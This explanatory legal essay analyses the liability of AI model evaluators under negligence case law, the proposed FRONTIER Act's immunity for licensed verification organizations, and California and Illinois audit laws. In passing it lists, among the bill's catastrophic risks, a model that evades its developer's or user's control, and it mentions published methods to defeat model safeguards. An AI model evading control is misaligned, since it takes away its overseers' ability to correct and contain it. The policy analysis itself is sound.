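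An evaluator can be held responsible only for what it undertook to check. Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died in 1999 with a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued Underwriters' Laboratories, which had certified such appliances as safe. In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc.* (2003), the California Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the laboratory had tested for fire, electric shock and sharp edges, but had never undertaken to test for the medical risks of asbestos. References to "public safety" on its website didn't widen that undertaking. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that examined a model only for deception would have a strong defense against the hospital, even if it used the general term "AI safety" in its press release.

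It is riskier for an evaluator to learn about a mistake and keep quiet. The judges in *Dekens* discussed an earlier case about a plumbing association that listed a plastic pipe as meeting its code. The association's tests then showed that the pipe did not meet the code, but it took eight more months to remove the listing. Meanwhile, a builder installed the pipe in a Sacramento apartment complex, where it decayed and damaged the property. The court allowed a negligence claim under section 324A. An AI evaluator that finds a serious hacking ability in a model it has already cleared would be unwise to wait until its next annual report to disclose it.

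Section 311 of the Restatement may suit the hospital even better. It makes a person who carelessly gives false information liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably relies on that information. The injured person doesn't have to be the one who relied on it, as long as the speaker should have expected the other person's actions to endanger people like them. The hospital would not need to have read the evaluator's report, so long as the developer relied on it when releasing the model.

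The California Court of Appeal applied this section in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969). A woman bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher. She alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court let her claim proceed because Hearst had sold the use of its seal and presented itself as a disinterested expert. Hearst argued that its statement that the shoes were "good ones" was an opinion and pointed to the seal's promise of a replacement or refund, but neither argument defeated the claim. The court refused to impose strict liability, which would have made Hearst pay even if it had been careful.

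The same court later held, in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), that a magazine was not liable merely for printing an advertisement. A nonprofit that publishes test results falls somewhere between the two magazines, because it claims expertise, as Hearst did, but isn't paid to help sell the model.

### Financial losses

People who lose only money find it much harder to sue. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., had a net worth of about $1.07 million. The importer was insolvent, and an employee had added more than $700,000 of fictitious sales to its books. Ultramares, a finance company, lent the importer money relying on the certificate and lost it when the importer went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

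In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the jury could find the audit careless, but that the accountants owed Ultramares, a lender, no duty of care. They had supplied 32 certified copies of the balance sheet and knew that their client, an importer, would show them to lenders, but not which lenders or for what loans. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the accountants with public weighers who had given a buyer of beans the wrong weight. The weighers were liable because informing that buyer was the whole purpose of the job.

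The rule in Section 552 of the Restatement is somewhat wider. People who carelessly supply false information in the course of business, to guide others in their business dealings, are liable for the financial loss it causes. They are liable only to the limited group they intend to guide, or know that their client intends to guide, and only for the kind of transaction they had in mind. Judges in a Massachusetts case excerpted in Harvard's *Economic Harm* refused to extend an auditor's liability to every foreseeable reader, partly because the client controls who receives the report.

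The law firm Severson describes how these limits applied to a certifier in a 2021 California case about chickens labeled as humanely raised. The buyer had suffered no physical injury and so could not use section 311. That left only section 552, which covers a limited class of claimants. An investor who buys a developer's shares after reading a public evaluation would probably fail for the same reason. A company might succeed if the evaluator knew that the developer would show that company the report before a particular sale, unless a non-reliance clause barred the claim.

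More people can sue for fraud than for negligence. In *Ultramares*, the court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim because the accountants had certified, as a fact, that the balance sheet matched the books, and a jury could find that they had never checked. Cardozo wrote that fraud "includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". An evaluator that invents test runs could face a fraud claim from readers it has never heard of.

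### How English courts have drawn the line

English judges reached a similar result on accountants. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), a company that had completed a takeover claimed it had relied on carelessly audited accounts. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the auditors owed it no duty. Under Lord Bridge's three-part test, the harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough, and it must be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose a duty. For financial loss from a careless statement, the case summary *Limitation of Loss from Negligent Mis-statement* gives narrower conditions. The speaker must know who will receive the statement and for what purpose, and the recipient must rely on it.

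The claim in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), better known as the *Nicholas H* after the ship involved, failed even though there was physical damage. In February 1986 the ship developed cracks while carrying cargo to Italy. A surveyor from a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition, recommended permanent repairs in Puerto Rico. The owners objected to the disruption, and the surveyor then approved temporary repairs. The ship sailed on March 2, the new welds cracked the next day, and it sank on March 9.

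The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but four of the five judges rejected the cargo owners' claim against the society. Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, stressed that such societies are nonprofits that work for the common good. He also reasoned that a duty of care would disturb the international rules that divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and would add another layer of insurance. Lord Lloyd dissented. He pointed out that the surveyor had dealt directly with a loaded ship, and he thought predictions about insurance costs were guesswork.

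AI evaluators could make the majority's argument about nonprofits, but the comparison is weaker because no international agreement divides the losses from AI between developers and victims.

Three years later, the Court of Appeal limited the scope of the shipping decision. In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), a passenger was hurt when a home-built aircraft crashed because its propeller did not match its gearbox. An inspector had approved the aircraft, and a flying association had issued the certificate it needed to fly. The court held that both owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse wrote that the *Nicholas H* decision was irrelevant to personal injury.

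Courts limit evaluators' liability even when someone is injured. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), a man in Bangladesh blamed arsenic in well water for his illness and sued the British body whose geologists had surveyed the water without testing for arsenic. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the geologists had no control over the water supply and no responsibility for making it safe.

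| What the defendant checked | Harm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company accounts (US, 1931) | Financial loss | Negligence claim failed |
| Fire extinguisher (US, 1967) | Injury | Claim went to trial |
| Shoes (US, 1969) | Injury | Claim could proceed |
| Appliances, but not for asbestos risks (US, 2003) | Death | Claim failed |
| Safety at a dairy (US, 2018) | Death | Claim could proceed |
| Company accounts (UK, 1990) | Financial loss | Claim failed |
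| Ship repairs (UK, 1995) | Lost cargo | Claim failed |
| Home-built aircraft (UK, 1998) | Injury | Court found a duty |
| Well water, but not for arsenic (UK, 2006) | Illness | Claim failed |

The kind of harm explains most of these results. Both claims for purely financial loss failed, and every claim that survived involved injury or death. Injured people still lost when the defendant had never undertaken to check for the danger that hurt them. Property damage is the least predictable, since the owners of the Sacramento apartments could sue the plumbing association but the cargo owners could not sue the classification society.

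### What a careful evaluator would have done

Suppose an evaluator spent three weeks with a model and reported that it found no serious cyber capability. The developer released the model, and an attacker used it to encrypt a hospital's records and shut down its patient monitors. The hospital lost $20 million, and a patient died.

An evaluator that misses a dangerous failure is not necessarily negligent. A jury would have to compare its work with that of a reasonably careful evaluator, and nobody has settled what such an evaluator does. Negligence law has long had the same problem with software. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software partly because the standard of care for its developers is hard to state.

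Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, compares two standards a court might use. Under "reasonable care", the jury decides what people in the field should do, and a defendant can lose even if it did what everyone else does. Under "customary care", which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, a professional is liable only for departing from established practice, and following a respectable minority practice is enough to avoid liability. Choi thinks customary care is arguably the better fit for AI developers while their methods are changing so fast. The argument applies at least as well to evaluators. The drawback of customary care is that evaluators would rarely be held liable for weak tests if the whole field's tests were weak, although Choi points out that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

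Under either standard, it would be hard for an evaluator to defend testing the wrong version, skipping tests it had promised to run, or ignoring a warning sign. The accountants in *Ultramares* said they had checked a sample of about 200 invoices, and Cardozo accepted that sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries. It was not adequate for a large, late addition to the ledger that had no support in the other books. None of the 17 invoices behind that entry was shown to be in the sample. An AI evaluator can also sample, but a careful one would want to know why a model that completed the hardest steps of a break-in then failed at an easy one.

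Careful work on other parts of an evaluation is not a complete defense to a negligence claim. In *Roy Griffin Davis v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*, an insurer had taken part in a factory safety survey that produced several hundred recommendations, including some about the machine at issue. One judge asked why inspectors who had found one deficiency on the machine had missed the other.

The hospital would probably have more success challenging the evaluator's written conclusion than how well it drew out the model's abilities. Experts can disagree about whether another prompt would have revealed the capability. The hospital could more easily show that "no serious cyber capability" was too strong a conclusion after three weeks of testing, and that the evaluator should have written that it found none with the methods and time it had.

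### Whether a better test would have prevented the attack

The hospital must also prove that the evaluator's carelessness caused the harm. It usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened if the evaluator had been careful. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a careful test would have found the hacking ability, a 70% chance that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model, and an 80% chance that the attacker could not have succeeded with another model. Each is likely on its own, but the chance that all three hold is only about 45% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8), which is below the required standard. Jurors seldom do this calculation and might well accept each step separately, but a good defense lawyer would show them the combined probability.

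The middle link depends on whether the developer relied on the report. The best evidence would be internal, such as minutes showing that the release committee waited for the evaluator's conclusion, or a safety policy that required an outside test before release. If the report arrived after the committee had decided, or if the developer's own tests had already found the ability, the evaluator can argue that its report made no difference. The developer's defense could help the hospital here, because a developer that says it was careful because it trusted the evaluator is also giving evidence of reliance.

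The evaluator would also blame the attacker. In *Peredia*, HR Mobile argued that the tractor driver had caused the death by not looking ahead. The court replied, in a part of its opinion not certified for publication, that one person's immediate fault doesn't rule out another's. It asked whether the consultant's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the death, the test California uses when several causes combine. It is harder to hold a third party responsible for a crime than for a driving mistake, and Choi notes that people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm, with exceptions, for example, when they have made the danger worse. But an evaluator hired to find out whether criminals could use a model for hacking would struggle to argue convincingly that such a crime was unforeseeable.

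All this assumes that the hospital knows which model the attacker used. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that victims may never learn that AI was involved.

### Which losses count

The patient's family has the strongest claim, because death is physical harm. Most American courts would also count the attack's permanent damage to monitors as physical harm. The hospital is less certain to recover its other losses, which may include overtime pay, the fees of specialists hired to rebuild its network, and revenue lost while it turned patients away. Choi explains that people can recover economic losses that follow from a physical injury, but courts often dismiss claims for economic loss alone. Cases about stolen data have become a notable exception.

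Encrypted records are hard to classify as either property damage or financial loss, because the disks still work but the hospital can't use the data on them. If a court treats the records as damaged property, the hospital can sue under sections 324A and 311 and may recover much of its $20 million. If the court treats the loss as purely financial, the hospital has to meet the requirements of section 552, which is nearly impossible for an organization that never saw the report. In that case, the family could win against the evaluator while the hospital recovers nothing from the evaluator for the same attack.

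### How a court would divide the damages

If the developer and the evaluator are both liable for the full $20 million, a jury would usually assign each a percentage of the fault, based on what each knew and could have prevented. The jury could also reduce the hospital's award if the hospital had ignored basic security.

States differ on whether the jury also assigns a share of the blame to the criminal, who will probably never pay. They also differ on whether each defendant pays only its own share or can be made to pay the full damages. The table uses the earlier three-to-one split of blame between the developer and the evaluator, and assumes that the developer can pay in full but the evaluator has only $1 million.

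| Rule | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | Hospital bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own share only, with 60% of the fault assigned to the attacker | $6 million | $1 million of the $2 million it owes | $13 million |
| Own share only, with no share for the attacker | $15 million | $1 million of the $5 million it owes | $4 million |
| Either defendant can be made to pay everything | $19 million | $1 million | $0 |

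In the last row, the hospital can collect the whole sum from the developer, which then recovers what it can from the evaluator. English law generally works this way when two defendants cause the same damage. In California, each defendant can be liable for all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

The rule that best protects the hospital also puts a well-insured evaluator at the most risk. If the developer goes bankrupt, an evaluator with a quarter of the blame may have to pay the full $20 million, or as much as its insurance and assets allow. Damages from a much larger attack might exceed what even a solvent developer could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it can pay.

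## Immunity for licensed evaluators in the proposed FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress would remove nearly all of this financial risk for some evaluators, but only in the largest disasters. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would set up a federal licensing system for IVOs and protect them from most lawsuits when a catastrophe follows a failure they missed. It would also require the government to revoke an IVO's license after many such misses, even if the IVO had been careful.

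### Which developers need an IVO

The bill requires more of larger developers. Any company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.

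Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must retain an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies meet this definition. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion and still be exempt if it had no revenue yet.

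The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its own rules, while the IVO judges whether those rules are good enough. The IVO assesses the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and fixes, including for models used only internally. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk also sets the boundary of the immunity. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must do so in one of these ways:

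- It gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer must give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems, so the IVO could rarely blame a miss on lack of access. The bill also sets a tight schedule.

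| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| IVO reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time | At least every six months |
| Developer tells the IVO how it will correct the problems | 14 days after it receives the report |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate | 7 days later |
| Developer reports to Commerce and publishes a redacted copy of the IVO's report | 30 days after it receives the report |
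| IVO sends a supplemental report if an earlier conclusion no longer holds | 7 days after it determines this |
| Developer sends Commerce its response to a supplemental report, with the IVO's opinion | 21 days after it receives the supplemental report |
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after it determines this |

Supplemental reports are meant for changes that make an old report misleading. Suppose someone publishes a way to defeat a model's safeguards on March 1, and the IVO concludes on March 5 that its last clean finding no longer holds. The IVO must tell the developer and Commerce by March 12. But the deadline depends on when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so it can extend the deadline by taking longer to decide.

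The IVO's lead partner signs each regular report and certifies that it "is accurate and does not omit any material information". The partner also certifies that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. Evaluators today write far more cautiously. The certification of accuracy lacks even a qualification like "to the best of our knowledge", so it would greatly help the injured person in an ordinary negligence case. The IVO's main protection would be the part of the report where it must describe the limits of its work.

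### The immunity, clause by clause

Section 5(q) makes an IVO "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for all claims for loss "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" the materialization of a catastrophic risk. The immunity applies only if the IVO assessed the frontier model involved and held a license at the time. If Commerce revoked the license the day after a disaster, the IVO would keep its immunity for the earlier assessment.

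"All claims" covers more than negligence. It probably includes fraud and may include the developer's own claims under its contract with the IVO. If an IVO had promised to indemnify the developer for missed failures, the developer might be unable to enforce that promise in the disasters where it most needed the money.

The bill is less clear about when an IVO has "assessed" a model. It defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework and practices, rather than a test of a particular model. If an internal model that the IVO never examined caused a disaster, injured people could argue that the immunity doesn't apply. The IVO would reply that its review covered everything the developer ran.

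The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO's willful misconduct proximately caused, meaning the misconduct was closely enough connected to the death or injury. The injured person or a representative can bring the claim. A hospital can't use the exception to recover the cost of rebuilding its network.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act (42 U.S.C. § 247d-6d), a 2005 law that protects makers and distributors of vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. The injured person must prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Under the Act, this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness.

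An IVO that ran only 20 of its 200 planned tests because its staff were tired would be careless. If its staff suspected a serious problem and didn't check, that might be reckless. Neither would be enough to trigger the exception to immunity. The exception might apply if a lead tester watched the model break into a server, deleted the result to keep the client, and signed the certificate knowing how dangerous the model was.

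Even then, the family of someone who died would need "clear and convincing evidence" of both the misconduct and its link to the death. This standard is higher than the usual "more likely than not" and, though it has no exact number, requires something close to high probability. In the hospital example, a careful test had about a 45% chance of preventing the attack. If the IVO found the hacking ability and hid it, the only remaining doubts are whether the developer would have acted on the finding (70%) and whether the attacker would have failed with another model (80%). An honest report would then have had a 56% chance of preventing the attack (0.7 × 0.8), which would satisfy the ordinary standard but probably not the higher one.

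Under the bill, an IVO has not committed willful misconduct "as a matter of law" if it acted consistently with its duties under section 5 and with all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. A judge could therefore dismiss the case before a jury heard it. This defense wouldn't help an IVO that lied in a report, because section 5(o) forbids knowing misrepresentations and omissions. An honest IVO would gain little from it except a quicker end to the case, since honest mistakes would hardly ever meet the definition of willful misconduct anyway.

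Families could bring these claims only in federal court, and they could not demand documents or testimony until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any request. This limit on evidence is probably the hardest obstacle, because a family would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing without seeing the IVO's emails or test records. The family would have the redacted public report, but it couldn't get the assessment materials from Commerce through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts them. An employee might come forward, but the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, an omission that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* and other commentaries have criticized.

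### What an IVO loses after a miss

The bill is much harsher about licenses. Section 3(c) lists several grounds on which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must revoke a license. Under section 3(c)(2)(C)(iv), an IVO loses its license if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. It can keep the license only by showing that it identified the failure in a report, that it recommended adequate corrections, and that the cause was the developer's failure to make those corrections rather than any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

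This rule applies even if nobody has been hurt and the Under Secretary hasn't found that the IVO was careless. The table shows what would happen if a model that failed the standard later caused a catastrophe.

| What the IVO did | Damages it might owe | License |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored | None | Keeps it |
| Tested carefully but missed the problem | None | Loses it |
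| Tested carelessly and missed the problem | None | Loses it |
| Found the problem and hid it | Some, for death or serious injury only | Loses it |

Careful and careless IVOs end up in the same place, whereas negligence law exists largely to tell them apart.

Revocation might be less automatic than the bill's text suggests. A disaster doesn't prove that a model failed the standard, because the standard weighs expected benefits against risks, and an acceptable risk can still turn out badly. The Under Secretary would also have approved the IVO's methods when granting the license, and might not want to announce that they were inadequate. If only two or three IVOs existed, removing one could leave developers with nobody to hire. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the Under Secretary would be an at-will appointee of the Secretary of Commerce and that the bill appropriates no money for the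 job.

A very large developer could also owe up to $1 million per violation for each day that it failed to retain an IVO, refused access or didn't respond to a report. The same fine applies if it makes a material misrepresentation in its own report to Commerce. The maximum rises to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. The bill doesn't direct any money from these fines to injured people.

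An IVO that knowingly lies faces no fine under the bill. Section 5(o) prohibits the lie, but the penalties in section 5(p) apply only to developers. If a developer and its IVO both knowingly gave Commerce the same false account of a test, only the developer could be fined, at $1 million a day. The IVO could lose its license for breaking section 5, and its staff might face prosecution under the general federal law against making false statements to the government, since IVOs send their reports to Commerce. The missing fine still looks like a gap the sponsors could easily close.

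### Three disasters

Suppose that an IVO carelessly overlooked a model's hacking ability, and that the model then provided a criminal with help that wasn't publicly available. Suppose also that a court values each death at $5 million and assigns 25% of the fault to the IVO. Each row below is a separate attack.

| Harm in a single incident | Total damages | IVO's share under ordinary negligence law | IVO's share under the bill |
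| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten deaths | $50 million | $12.5 million | Probably $12.5 million |
| A thousand deaths | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | $0 |
| Property loss, with no serious injuries | $2 billion | $500 million | $0 |

Ten deaths fall well below the threshold of 50, so the families could probably sue the IVO for negligence. But the IVO might argue that the risk had materialized on a smaller scale and that the families' claims at least "relate to" it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk by what a model could do, and a model that could have killed thousands may kill only ten. The more natural reading is that a risk of killing more than 50 people hasn't materialized when ten have died. The same phrase appears in the list of incidents that developers must report within 72 hours, so a court that read it broadly to protect IVOs would have trouble reading it narrowly there.

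With a thousand deaths, the immunity clearly applies. To recover from the IVO, the families would have to prove willful misconduct, not just carelessness.

The owners in the $2 billion case have even less recourse. The exception covers only death and serious physical injury, so they couldn't recover from the IVO even if it had found the problem and lied about it. It is hard to see a good reason for this result. Immunity for honest mistakes may bring more evaluators into the market, but the law shouldn't try to attract evaluators that need immunity for lying.

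The bill preserves generally applicable state laws, so injured people could still sue the developer for negligence in all three cases. Depending on how the state divides damages, a solvent developer might have to pay the full $5 billion for the thousand deaths, or the families might be unable to recover the $1.25 billion that the jury assigned to the immune IVO.

If the criminal had attacked only the hospital that lost $20 million and one patient, ordinary negligence law would apply to its claim against the IVO. If the same attack hit 200 hospitals with similar losses, the total would be $4 billion. The IVO would then probably be immune if a court treated the attack as one incident, and the hospital could lose its claim because the IVO's mistake had hurt more people.

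Lawyers would argue over which losses count toward the $1 billion threshold. The bill counts damage to intangible property, which could include encrypted records, but it may not count overtime pay or lost revenue. An IVO would normally want a court to treat encrypted records as a purely financial loss, because that defeats most negligence claims. To reach the threshold, however, it would have to argue that the records were property.

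The definition also requires a catastrophic risk to be foreseeable, so an IVO that claims immunity is in effect admitting that the disaster it failed to warn about was foreseeable. If the court found the disaster unforeseeable, the immunity wouldn't apply, but a negligence claim would probably fail anyway.

### Subcontractors and other evaluators

An IVO may subcontract specialized work, such as testing for biological risks or attacking the model's safeguards. Under the House of Representatives bill, a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of the retaining IVO" and must meet every obligation that applies to the IVO for that work. It is safer to assume that an unlicensed subcontractor does not share the IVO's immunity, because the clause's heading refers only to obligations and the immunity protects an IVO that held a license. A subcontractor could still argue that standing in the IVO's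 place gives it immunity too.

If so, families who couldn't sue the IVO for carelessness could sue the small team it had hired. An indemnity from the IVO might not protect that team, because the IVO could argue that its immunity from "all claims for loss" also covers the team's claim for reimbursement. A cautious subcontractor would probably want its own license, or a promise from the developer to cover its losses.

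The annual compliance auditors under section 4(c) don't need a license, and the immunity doesn't cover them. They can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie their pay to the result. They examine internal controls and sign the findings, but they don't decide whether the framework is good enough. They would therefore face more legal risk than licensed evaluators while doing a narrower job. The narrower scope also limits that risk, because courts usually hold evaluators responsible only for what they undertook to check.

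If a licensed IVO both assessed a developer's model and did a compliance audit for that developer, the immunity might also protect it from claims over a careless audit, because the immunity depends on whether the IVO assessed the model. A competitor that did only compliance audits would not have this protection. Neither would METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that work under voluntary agreements, unless they obtained licenses.

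### The arguments over immunity

The immunity has attracted little discussion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the IVOs' duties and the developers' fines but doesn't mention the immunity, and neither does King's long defense of the bill.

The software company Airia says in *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit* that a similar shield in an earlier draft would encourage evaluators to enter the market by reducing their exposure to lawsuits. The thousand-death example supports this. If an IVO earned $5 million a year in fees, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most thorough audits, it would need 250 years to pay its $1.25 billion share, even before expenses.

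Concentrating liability on the developer is also reasonable, because the developer decides whether to release the model and usually has far more money. An evaluator with $1 million in assets could pay only 0.02% of a $5 billion judgment, so losing the right to sue it would cost the families almost nothing. They would lose much more if the evaluator were a large accounting firm or had substantial insurance.

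These arguments justify limiting an IVO's liability more clearly than removing it. Congress could cap what a careless IVO owes at some multiple of its fees, which would keep the IVO solvent while still giving it a financial reason to be careful. The bill instead relies on licensing to discourage carelessness. King argues that IVOs would have to deliver rigorous results or lose their licenses, and that developers would avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

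The argument about reputation is weaker than the one about licenses, because developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. A developer may well dislike an incompetent IVO, but it may also dislike one that finds too many problems. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this arrangement a key design flaw and proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake.

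In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes the same danger in Illinois's audit law. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause developers the least trouble, restrained only by the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would remove even that restraint for catastrophic harm. Bullock thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards could work better than Illinois's short statute. But these rules depend on the Commerce Department, and Bullock doubts it would make them a priority under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

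The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, which comes with a federal fund that can compensate people seriously injured by a protected product, even if nobody was at fault. The FRONTIER Act copies the PREP Act's protection for defendants but has no such fund for injured people who lose a claim as a result. This omission seems to deserve more attention than it has received.

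The bill would block state laws on AI audits, safety disclosures and incident reporting as soon as it took effect. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that a market of federal evaluators will take years to set up. Large developers would have up to a year to hire their first compliance auditor. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. In the meantime, Illinois could not enforce its own audit requirement.

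### The June draft and the bill's prospects

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan released on June 4. The draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to retain an IVO to check both its compliance and the adequacy of its safety framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office states that IVOs "are immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". As summarized, the immunity applied to disasters of any size and had no exception for willful misconduct, so it would have stopped the hospital from suing the IVO over its $20 million loss.

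The July version is therefore better for people hurt in smaller incidents. It also appears stricter about licenses. The June summary lists lack of independence, obsolete methods and noncompliance as grounds for revoking a license, but not a missed failure. But the draft's audit provisions would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass another law to end the immunity.

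Supporters of stronger AI regulation have mostly welcomed the changes, though mainly for reasons unrelated to immunity. Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden so many state laws. King reports that Bullock called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill by early September beyond its July referral to two House committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront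 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

The bill will lapse if both houses haven't passed it by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Its six sponsors are evenly split between Republicans and Democrats, which should help, although the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Until some version becomes law, evaluators of frontier models have no federal immunity for what they miss. That includes the auditors six companies have promised the White House they will hire by December 31.

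## State laws in California and Illinois

California and Illinois enacted laws about outside AI evaluators in 2026, and neither gives evaluators immunity. California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Under the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the largest developers must hire an auditor every year, though the act doesn't license auditors.

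In the original version of SB 813, a certificate from a private body would have protected a developer from injury lawsuits. Legislators removed that protection before the bill passed. Connecticut enacted a milder form of it in spring 2026, and other states may follow.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill on occupational therapists' patient records, then replaced its text in March with a plan for certifying AI. The state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an early name for IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the later versions and the legislature's analyses of them.

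| Version | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
| --- | --- |
| March 26, 2025 | A certificate is a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | A court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person offers contrary evidence |
| January 5, 2026 | None |
| July 2, 2026 | An audit that follows an official standard is relevant but not conclusive |
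| September 9, 2026 (signed) | Same as July |

The March version came close to giving developers full immunity. It made certification an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true. The hospital could have proved that the developer ignored three internal warnings about its model's hacking ability and still lost if the model was certified on the day of the attack.

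The defense also extended beyond developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described a company that buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Read literally, the text also covered certifiers, so a certifier sued for careless work could have used its own certificate as a defense.

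The committee approved the bill in April only with amendments. The May version replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that applied only to developers. The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee for the rest of 2025. McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026, and the Senate passed the bill 31–7 three weeks later.

### What the presumption would have changed

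Suppose that the presumption had become law and that the model used against the hospital held a valid certificate. The hospital's negligence claim against the developer would have gone roughly like this:

1. The developer shows that the model was certified when the attack happened. The court must now assume that the developer took reasonable care.
2. The hospital offers evidence that it didn't. This might be an engineer's unanswered warning, logs of a test that the developer skipped, or an expert who thinks the safeguards were far below the industry's usual standard.
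3. The judge decides whether this is "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". If it isn't, the claim fails.
4. If it is, the presumption drops away, and the jury decides whether the developer was more likely than not careless.
5. The hospital still has to prove that the carelessness caused the attack to succeed, and how much it lost.

At the second step, the hospital would need evidence about the developer's conduct, such as proof that the developer had hidden records from the certifier. Showing that the certificate was wrong would not be enough, because a certifier can miss a hacking ability even if the developer gave it everything it asked for and had no reason to doubt the result.

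The presumption would have added little protection in an ordinary California negligence case, because the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It also wouldn't have affected claims that don't depend on carelessness, such as product defect claims, whereas the March defense would have defeated those too.

The presumption would probably have mattered most in smaller cases. Suppose expert evidence costs $200,000 and a plaintiff who pays for it wins 60% of the time. The hospital would spend that to pursue $20 million. Someone with a $300,000 injury would recover only $180,000 on average (0.6 × $300,000), less than the evidence would cost. The same person might need experts under ordinary law too, but many cases settle before either side pays for them, and a developer with a certificate would have less reason to settle early.

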